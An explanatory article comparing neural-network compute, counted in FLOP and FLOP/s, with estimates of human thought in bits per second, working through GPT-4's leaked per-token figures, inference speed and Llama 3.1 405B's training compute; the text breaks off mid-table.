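# Comparing the computation of neural networks with the information rate of human thought

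## Operations, bits and seconds

Engineers usually describe the size of a large neural network by the number of multiplications and additions a computer performs to train it or to get an answer from it. Psychologists and neuroscientists who quantify human thought have mostly measured it in bits per second. Some writers on AI governance now compare the two measures to show how much faster machines are than the people whose job is to supervise them. For instance, Kamble (2026) puts conscious human thought at 10 to 120 bits per second and current AI systems at hundreds of trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

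Dividing the machine's operations per second by the person's bits per second cancels the seconds and leaves some trillions of operations per bit. This ratio may be worth knowing, but it can't be used to work out how many times faster the machine is, just as litres of petrol per kilometre can't be used to work out which of two cars is faster. A "times faster" claim requires two figures that count the same thing at the same place, either inside the system or at its output, and that are both rates or both totals. Comparing bits adds a further condition, because the number of bits in a message depends on what its receiver already expects.

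### What the machine computes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and outputs 1,000 has about a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. Large networks have hundreds of billions of parameters.

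Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A forward pass is one run of data through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text, so a model normally writes one token per pass.

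Training sets the parameters. The computer runs a forward pass on existing text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts the parameters slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In a forward pass, each parameter is typically used in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about two FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives this rule layer by layer. The layer with a million parameters needs about two million FLOP. The rule has exceptions. Some image networks use the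 same parameter many times in a single pass, and the step that turns tokens into lists of numbers is a look-up with no arithmetic.

Two counts of the operations in the same pass can differ by a factor of two. Many chips carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts the pair as two, which is also the usual convention on chip makers' data sheets.

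### FLOP and FLOP/s

A number of FLOP is a total count of operations. A chip's speed is a rate, written FLOP/s in this terminology, and multiplying it by a time gives a total in FLOP. An older unit, the petaflop/s-day, is also a total despite the "per second" in its name, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. It is the work done by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or a little under 10^20 FLOP.

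The abbreviation "FLOPS" is ambiguous because its last letter can stand for "second" or mark a plural, so it can refer to a rate or a total. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for dropping it, and the discussion under the post includes an example of the confusion. Somebody in an online chat had read that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 "flops". This person concluded that the training had used ten million times more than the brain, and asked why there was still no machine as intelligent as a human. But the brain figure, which is contested, is a rate in operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is a total number of operations. Dividing the total by the rate gives 10^7 seconds, so if both figures are right, training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as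 a single brain does in about 116 days.

Policy papers contain the same mistake. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the unit for compute thresholds as floating-point operations per second, but the thresholds it lists, from 10^24 to 10^26, are totals for a training run. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns against this mistake.

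The distinction matters in law because regulators use both quantities. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 attached reporting duties to training runs above a certain total and, separately, to large computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. Proposals for international agreements also use both, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares them. Aguirre's proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster at that speed limit would need ten million seconds, or 116 days, to reach the total. In practice it would need more than a year, since real training jobs get perhaps 30 per cent of a chip's advertised speed, the share that Epoch AI recommends assuming for large language models. Miotti's proposal has the same total but a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster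 at that limit would take over three years to reach the total even at full advertised speed, so developers would probably run into the speed limit first.

FLOP/s also doesn't measure how fast a machine thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from a few years ago, estimates that speed for the chips of its day. Their clocks tick about a billion times a second, but a matrix multiplication big enough to use the chip well takes at least 100 microseconds. A language model with about 100 layers has to do some 200 of these in sequence, because each needs the result of the one before. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second in any one answer. The hardware can work on many other people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, and a high FLOP/s figure mostly reflects this parallel work. The essay's numbers are now dated, but the total work a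 chip does per second is still a different quantity from the speed of a single answer.

### What a bit measures

Bits measure how far a message narrows down the possibilities, not effort. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, Claude Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and set aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A fair coin toss selects one of two equally likely outcomes and carries one bit, while two tosses select one of four and carry two bits. In general, a selection from M equally likely possibilities carries log2 M bits, so a fair die roll carries log2 6, or about 2.58 bits.

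Where the possibilities are not equally likely, a rare outcome carries more information than a common one. An outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy:

H = −Σ p log2 p

If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits of information because it is likely, while tails carries 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each comes up, is 0.47 bits per toss. With a good code, the results of a thousand tosses would fit into about 470 binary digits.

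Like a toss of the bent coin, a letter of English text carries less information than it would if all outcomes were equally likely. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log2 26, or 4.70 bits. But E is far more common than Q, and H tends to follow T. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated 4.14 bits per letter for a reader who knows the letter frequencies, 3.56 for one who also knows the preceding letter, and about 3.3 for one who knows the preceding two. The tables of letter combinations went no further, so Shannon turned to people, who know many longer patterns.

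In the experiment, a subject who knew an unfamiliar passage up to a certain point guessed the next character until the guess was right. In one sample of 102 characters, including spaces, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and on the second 8 times; only 8 characters took more than five guesses. Shannon then imagined that the subject had an identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the passage from just the list of guess numbers (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2 and so on), so the list contains all the information in the text. Since the list consists mostly of ones, its entropy is low, and the formula above, applied to the frequencies of ones, twos, threes and so on, gives an upper bound for the entropy of the text. A second formula gives a lower bound. For subjects who knew the preceding 100 letters, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character,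 which Shannon summarized as about one bit per letter of English.

Language models can play the same game, and they improve on a ranked list of guesses by giving a probability for every possible next token. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. Converted to bits, their result is about 3.7 per token, which is again roughly one bit per character at three to four characters per token.

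This figure varies with the amount of preceding text and the type of text, so it is not a constant of the English language. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models on a large collection of web pages. With 100 characters of preceding text, the models' estimates were within Shannon's bounds. The estimates kept falling slowly as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Values for poetry were well above those for web pages and encyclopedia articles, and Zhong and colleagues found the lowest values in children's stories.

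The number of bits therefore depends on both the text and the receiver. The same letter in the middle of a novel carries 4.7 bits for a receiver who knows only the alphabet, about one bit for a fluent reader who has just read the preceding page, and none for someone who has memorized the book. Wrong expectations add bits. A receiver who assumes the bent coin is fair, and picks a code to match, uses a full bit per toss when 0.47 would be enough. The figures from language models are, strictly speaking, upper bounds because they include the extra bits that result from the model's errors about the text.

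The choice of receiver can change an estimate of human speed by a large factor. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates human behavior at 10 bits per second. One of its examples is a typist who makes ten keystrokes a second, at one bit each. For a receiver that treats 27 characters as equally likely at every stroke, the same typing would come to about 48 bits per second.

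### Three meanings of "throughput"

Writers use "throughput" for the rate of a system's internal operations, the capacity of a channel, and the information that actually reaches a receiver. Channel capacity is the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information. Shannon's example was the teletype, a telegraph that prints text. With 32 symbols, each represents five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. Shannon added that this is a maximum and that the actual rate depends on the input. A teletype that sends ten characters per second has a capacity of 50 bits per second. It delivers about 10 bits per second to an English reader if the characters spell ordinary English, and almost none if it keeps printing the letter A at the same speed.

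The information rate of an output does not determine how much arithmetic went into producing it. A program might do 10^15 operations to test whether a large number is prime and then print "yes" or "no", which is one bit at most. A disk drive reading out stored random digits delivers millions of bits per second and does almost no arithmetic. Language models do a great deal of arithmetic for each token they write, and many now also generate reasoning tokens, which require more computation. OpenAI bills these tokens as output but does not show them in the answer.

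Capacity is an upper limit on delivered information, so it does not need its own column. The cases then fall into four cells, depending on whether the system is a machine or a human and whether the quantity is internal operations or delivered bits.

| | Internal operations (FLOP, FLOP/s) | Delivered information (bits, bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | Operations per token; operations in a training run; legal thresholds for training | Information in a language model's answer |
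| **Human** | Estimates of the brain's computing power | Rates from typing, speech and memory tasks; what a person can report after a glance |

Kamble compares the top left cell, a computer's operations, with the bottom right, a person's bits, so the units differ. Comparing cells in the same column keeps the unit the same, but each column has its own difficulty. In the left column, somebody has to decide which events in a brain count as an operation. In the right column, the person's bits and the model's bits have to be measured against the same expectations, or the ratio will mostly reflect the choice of receiver. Outsiders have to estimate the top left cell for most well-known commercial models because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out, no count of their training operations has been published, even though a computer's arithmetic should be the easiest of the four quantities to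 count.

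## One token from GPT-4: 560 billion operations or 560 trillion?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size. That July, Patel and Wong (2023) reported the model's design and running costs in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for subscribers of the research firm SemiAnalysis. The details soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, one of the copies on other websites, lists about 280 billion parameters and "560 TFLOPs" for a forward pass, compared with 3,700 for a model that used all of its 1.8 trillion parameters every time. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these details, so they are outsiders' estimates of a model that the company has long since replaced.

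The T stands for tera, or a trillion, so the figure is 560 trillion operations per token. KDnuggets (2023) repeats it but explains teraflops as a measure of a chip's performance, which treats a total as a rate. Kamble also gives 560 trillion operations for a single forward pass. But 280 billion parameters can't account for that many operations.

### Two operations per parameter

With one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, the cost in FLOP of processing one token in a network with N parameters is about

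C ≈ 2N

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues applied this count to the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In the standard design, the attention part has 4d² parameters and the feed-forward part has 8d², so a model with L layers has about 12Ld² parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives 1.47 billion parameters and 2.95 billion FLOP per token.

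This N leaves out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the last step of the pass, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) counts that step as two FLOP per vocabulary entry per unit of width. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so the step adds 161 million FLOP, or about 5 per cent. The share shrinks as models grow, because the step's FLOP count rises in proportion to the width, while the parameter count rises with the square of the width. Engineers still use the rule of two FLOP per parameter, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) starts from it.

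### The missing factor of a thousand

Two times 280 billion is 560 billion, not 560 trillion. The leaked figure of 3,700 trillion for the version that uses every parameter contains the same error. Two times 1.8 trillion is 3.6 trillion, or closer to 3.7 trillion with the unrounded parameter count. Both figures would be correct with the prefix giga (a billion) instead of tera (a trillion), so somebody probably wrote the wrong prefix.

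The rest of the leak supports the smaller figure. LMU Munich lists a training total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and 13 trillion training tokens, or 1.65 trillion FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass alone, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. A forward pass therefore takes about 550 billion FLOP per token.

If each forward pass took 560 trillion FLOP, training would have taken 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP. According to the leak, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Even at their full advertised speed, those chips would have needed almost 90 years to do that much computation, so the 560 trillion figure is inconsistent with the account it comes from. This doesn't confirm the size of GPT-4, since whoever wrote down the training total may well have calculated it from the same parameter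 count.

The leaked account and KDnuggets both give 560 trillion operations as the figure for generating one token. That figure would be about right for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words, which GPT-4 could process in a single pass at 560 billion operations per token.

### Total and active parameters

According to the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which is how it could have 1.8 trillion parameters but use only 280 billion of them for each token. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each mixture-of-experts layer has its own set of alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer combines their outputs. The parameters that run for a given token are called active parameters, and the N in the 2N rule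 is the number of them.

A mixture-of-experts model selects experts separately for each token at each layer. This is much finer-grained than the name suggests, and finer than the roles, such as coding or formatting, that KDnuggets describes for the experts in GPT-4. In the first few layers of DeepSeek's V4 models, a fixed formula assigns the experts from the token's identity number alone, whatever the text is about.

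*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B, a small model of this type, as its example. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters rather than 8 × 7 = 56 billion, because the eight experts in each layer share one attention part. Two of the eight experts run for each token, so 13 billion parameters are active. Mixtral needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but as much memory as one with 47 billion, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

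The leaked description of GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and 55 billion shared parameters for attention, for a total of 1.83 trillion. Each token uses two experts and the shared parameters, which make 277 billion, rounded to 280 billion in the leak. A few weeks earlier, the programmer George Hotz had described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. His total is nearly the same, so the total parameter count doesn't show which description is right. But if two of his larger experts ran for each token, at least 440 billion parameters would be active and the computation would be at least 880 billion FLOP. The true number of operations per token might therefore differ from 560 billion by a factor of about one and a half.

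Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use a far smaller share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to the developer's description (*Kimi K3*). Its router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token.

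| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 billion |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 560 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion |

Kimi K3 has about seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, but it uses only about a quarter as much arithmetic per token.

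A published count of FLOP per token can also refer to training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives about 250 billion for an earlier DeepSeek model with 37 billion active parameters, and 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion. The 2N rule would give 74 billion and 810 billion. The published values are roughly three times higher because they match the computation needed to train on a token, about six FLOP per parameter. Using them for writing a token would overstate the computation threefold.

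### Attention over long inputs

Attention also involves arithmetic that uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text. To process a new token, each layer computes a score for every earlier token. Each score takes d multiplications and about d additions, or 2d FLOP. The layer then uses the scores as weights to add up lists of d numbers from the earlier tokens, which takes another 2d FLOP per earlier token. With n earlier tokens and L layers, the new token requires an extra 4Lnd FLOP.

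The formula in Kaplan and colleagues has a 2 where this one has a 4:

C ≈ 2N + 2Lnd

Here n is the length of the whole text, and on average only half of that text comes before a given token. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) gives the version with a 4 for models such as Google's BERT, in which every token also uses the tokens after it.

For GPT-2 with its maximum input of 1,024 tokens, the extra term for attention is 2 × 48 × 1,024 × 1,600, or 157 million FLOP. That is about 5 per cent of the 2.95 billion for the parameters. In the standard design, the ratio of the attention term to the parameter term is n/(12d), so attention in GPT-2 would take as much computation as the parameters at 19,200 tokens, and a wider model would need a longer text to reach that point.

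Many models now accept a million tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. If it used conventional attention of the same width, attention for a token written after a million others would require 4 × 61 × 1,000,000 × 7,168 FLOP, or about 1.75 trillion, which is 18 times the 98 billion for the model's active parameters.

DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of this computation by compressing the earlier text. Some layers merge the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry, score the entries with a lighter, low-precision calculation and run full attention on only the 1,024 with the highest scores. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 per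 cent as much arithmetic per token as the previous model, V3.2, despite having more active parameters. The 2N rule is still a good approximation for short texts, but an estimate for very long ones has to account for how the model handles attention.

Attention adds too few operations to bring GPT-4's total to 560 trillion, though. The leak gives 120 layers but no width. If the width were 10,000, the term 4Lnd would reach 560 trillion only after about 117 million tokens of text, and GPT-4 accepted at most about 32,000 at its release.

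### Why operations do not determine speed

Nvidia advertises the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 560 billion FLOP per token, each chip could generate about 560 tokens per second if arithmetic were the only constraint.

The chip also has to fetch the parameters from its memory. At the common precision of 16 bits, a parameter takes up two bytes, so 280 billion of them take up 560 gigabytes. The A100's memory delivers about 2,000 gigabytes per second. If the hardware wrote a single answer and fetched all the active parameters afresh for each token, it would manage fewer than four tokens per second per chip. (One A100 can't hold the whole model, so both figures are a chip's share of what a cluster could do.)

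The leaked costs suggest a speed between these limits. LMU Munich lists $0.0049 per 1,000 tokens on a cluster of 128 A100s. The same page lists the training run at $63 million, which implies a little over a dollar per chip per hour. At that rate the cluster costs about $140 an hour, so to match the listed cost per token it has to produce about 29 million tokens an hour, or about 60 per chip per second. This is an estimate built on other estimates, but it is about a tenth of the arithmetic limit and more than 15 times the limit for a single answer.

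Batching accounts for most of the gap between 4 and 60. The operator groups requests from many users, and the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to all of them. In the time the A100 needs to fetch one byte, it can do 156 FLOP. Each request uses a two-byte parameter for two FLOP, or one per byte, so keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 156 simultaneous requests. A mixture-of-experts model needs even more, because the requests in a batch use different experts and the chip has to fetch them all. Each request also has its own KV cache, which stores attention data from its earlier tokens. The chip must read this cache for every new token and usually can't share it between users.

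Patel and Wong use the memory limit to explain why OpenAI would choose a mixture of experts. They calculate that a server with eight H100s, the successor to the A100, could not generate 33 tokens per second for one user with a dense model of a trillion parameters. They chose that speed to keep up with a very fast reader. Even at 20 tokens per second, the server would use less than 5 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

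Larger batches raise a server's total output but slow down each user's answer. The vendor OpenZeka ran Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. A single user received 101 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous users, each received 27, for a total of about 1,700. Total output rose 17-fold, while the arithmetic per token stayed roughly the same.

### Reading and writing

A model reads faster than it writes. All the tokens of a prompt are available at the start, so the chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of them in parallel. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't process the tokens of a single answer in parallel. Reading speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, while writing speed depends mainly on how fast it can fetch parameters from memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the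 developers of a widely used program for running models, recommends separate machines for the two jobs in large installations.

Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, apart from attention. Reading 1,000 tokens and writing 50 therefore takes roughly the arithmetic of 1,050 tokens, though writing the 50 may well take longer than reading the 1,000. Prices partly reflect this difference in time. *Kimi K3*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

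A figure in tokens per second can thus mean very different things. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip on coding tasks, at 50 tokens per second per user. OpenZeka's 64 users received about 216 tokens per second per chip. The workloads differed, but the gap is probably mainly because SemiAnalysis counts the tokens read as well as those written, and a coding agent reads far more than it writes.

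The speed of a single answer is the relevant figure for comparison with a person. Artificial Analysis measured a median of 167 tokens per second across the companies that offer the April 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The median for open-weight models of similar size was 57. vLLM reached 118 tokens per second with Kimi K3 for one user on 16 of Nvidia's recent chips. At 208 billion FLOP per token, the 16 chips together performed about 25 trillion FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the advertised speed of one A100, a chip from 2020.

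Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the proposals that come before the first one it rejects. This raised vLLM's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The gain was largest on predictable text, with about 4.7 accepted tokens per step in coding and 2.6 in creative writing. With vLLM's recommended seven proposals per step, the large model does about eight tokens' worth of arithmetic per step, so each accepted token takes roughly two to three times as many operations as it would without speculative decoding, but is generated sooner.

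Speculative decoding loses its advantage once the chips are busy. In OpenZeka's tests, it raised a single user's speed from 101 to 188 tokens per second. With 64 users, it cut each user's speed from 27 to 11, because the work on rejected proposals took capacity away from other answers.

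## Llama 3.1 405B: counting a training run in two ways

An outsider can estimate the arithmetic in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Few developers publish enough for both calculations, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Newer models have since overtaken it, but it is still a good example because it is dense, so its number of active parameters is known.

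### Six operations per parameter

For each token, the backward pass in training takes about four FLOP per parameter, on top of the two for the forward pass. Epoch AI derives the four from two calculations that the computer makes in each layer. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error, by multiplying the error at the parameter's output by the number that came in at its input. The other finds how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, by multiplying the errors at the outputs by the parameters, because the layer before it needs those values for its own corrections. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, just like the forward pass. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about

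C ≈ 6ND

The computer also has to update the parameters, but only once per batch of text. Most of Llama's batches had 16 million tokens, so the updates add negligible computation per token. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, D includes every repetition.

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

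A single H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, would take about 1,200 years to do this computation at its full advertised speed. Meta reports the same total amount of computation, but probably used the same formula, so its figure doesn't independently confirm this one.

The formula leaves out the part of attention that uses no parameters. Nvidia's instructions for testing chips with this model give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a training sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion FLOP per token, while 6N is 2.43 trillion. The omitted part of attention presumably accounts for most of the extra 9 per cent. At Nvidia's figure per token, the 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

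Developers also use the formula in reverse, to decide how large a model to train with the computing power they have. Meta trained a series of small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, and found the size that predicted text best at each budget. It then extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 4,000 times the largest test, and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The tests also showed that the exact balance between model size and amount of text matters less as budgets grow, so a somewhat smaller model trained on more text would have done nearly as well. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ in size, and in how much computation each answer takes.

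*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, still calls 6ND the standard approximation and uses the active parameters as N for mixture-of-experts models. Trinity Large, one of the models it compares, has 400 billion parameters in total, almost as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and was trained on slightly more text, 17 trillion tokens. But only 13 billion parameters are active for each token, so its training took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/29 of Llama's. An outsider who knew the total size but had to guess the active share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

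### Thirty-one million chip-hours

The second method needs no information about the model:

C ≈ chip time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used, and as 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit peak, Meta's hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a working speed of about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 16,384 chips, which is a utilization of 41 per cent. The estimate is then

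30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 17 per cent more than 6ND gives. Interruptions probably explain much of the gap, if the listed hours include them. Meta measured the 400 trillion while the job was running, but the job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Planned maintenance or changes accounted for 47 of the stops, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the rest. Because all the chips work on the same step together, one failed chip can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Software handled nearly all of these restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta reports that more than 90 per cent of the time was spent on useful training. Subtracting a full 10 per cent lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10^25.

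The rest may come from attention. If Meta's engineers included attention when they calculated the working speed, as is usual, the estimate from chip-hours should match the 4.1 × 10^25 from Nvidia's count rather than the 3.8 × 10^25 from 6ND. The two would match if the chips did useful work 93 per cent of the time. But the match is partly luck, because the last stage of pre-training, with sequences of 131,072 tokens, ran at 380 trillion FLOP/s instead of 400, and the listed hours may include some later training on instructions and conversations.

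Recomputation can also make the two methods give different results. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Many developers discard some and calculate them again later, which can add as many as two FLOP per parameter per token. The chips do this extra work, but 6ND excludes it. The kind of utilization that Meta reports also excludes it, because it counts only the operations the model needs. Recomputation doesn't explain much of the difference here, because Meta had enough memory to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without it.

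Even when training ran without interruption, the chips computed at less than half the speed Nvidia advertises, because they had to wait for data from memory and from each other. Meta spread the model's layers over 16 groups of chips, and a group sat idle if the previous one hadn't finished. Utilization fell from 43 per cent on 8,192 chips to 41 per cent on 16,384, because Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens and each chip had less to do between exchanges of data.

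Most developers don't publish their utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, gives a typical range of 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Using that range and the chip-hours alone, an outsider would have estimated Llama's training at 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close enough for most purposes, but Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that doesn't require guessing the utilization.

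### What belongs in the total

Both methods become harder to apply when developers use less precise numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly with 8-bit numbers, on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so multiplying 8-bit numbers takes less work. Each multiplication still counts as one FLOP in 6ND, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision. Its database lists V3's total as 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a tenth of Llama's, although most of V3's operations were less precise.

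In the chip-hours method, the peak speed to use depends on the number format. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million H800-hours for V3, which works out to 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion for 8-bit. Utilization was thus 34 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 22 per cent of the 8-bit peak. An estimate based only on the hours and the format, assuming 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak, would be 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.8 times the figure in the database.

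Operations are harder to count for reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing a token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes another 6N, so an attempt that the developer discards takes about a quarter as many operations as one used for training. Counting the operations therefore requires knowing how many tokens the model wrote and what share of them it learned from, and developers rarely publish either. Chip-hours don't help much, because writing leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training on text. For reinforcement learning they give 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, so the same chip-hours could represent 20 times as many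 operations at 20 per cent utilization as at 1 per cent.

This uncertainty hardly affected the total when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Most language models used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training, the main stage on ordinary text, as for post-training, which covers everything after it. That changed with the reasoning models of late 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and stated that the model had used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as its predecessor, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

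The training text can also come from another model. Meta used its older Llama 2 to judge the quality of web pages, and used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in the Llama 3 family. The smallest of these, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by 6ND. Adding the training of the 405B model would make the smaller model's total more than 50 times larger. That seems too much, since the large model also had other uses, but leaving it out entirely counts none of the computation behind its help. Epoch AI raises this problem without settling it.

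The problem is larger when the two models belong to different companies. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose. An estimate of the arithmetic used to train a MiniMax model leaves out all the arithmetic used to train Claude.

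A count of the final run also omits the experiments before it and the models that the developer never released. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of that total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Either way, a single model's training total covers a small part of the computing that produced it, so a law with a compute threshold has to specify which computing counts.

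### Estimating GPT-4.5 from the outside

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without publishing its size, training text or hardware. Epoch AI had more evidence about the chips than about the model, so it started with the chips. It judged the likely site to be a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and used satellite images and another group's estimate to put the number of chips there at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Training probably ran from May to September 2024, which gave a range of 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so for each, Epoch AI sees a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it.

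Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate the cost of the run, but the same ranges can also be used to estimate its computation in FLOP. The calculation below uses the H100's 16-bit peak speed and a utilization of 30 per cent. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range, which is above the low end by the same factor as it is below the high end.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
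| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
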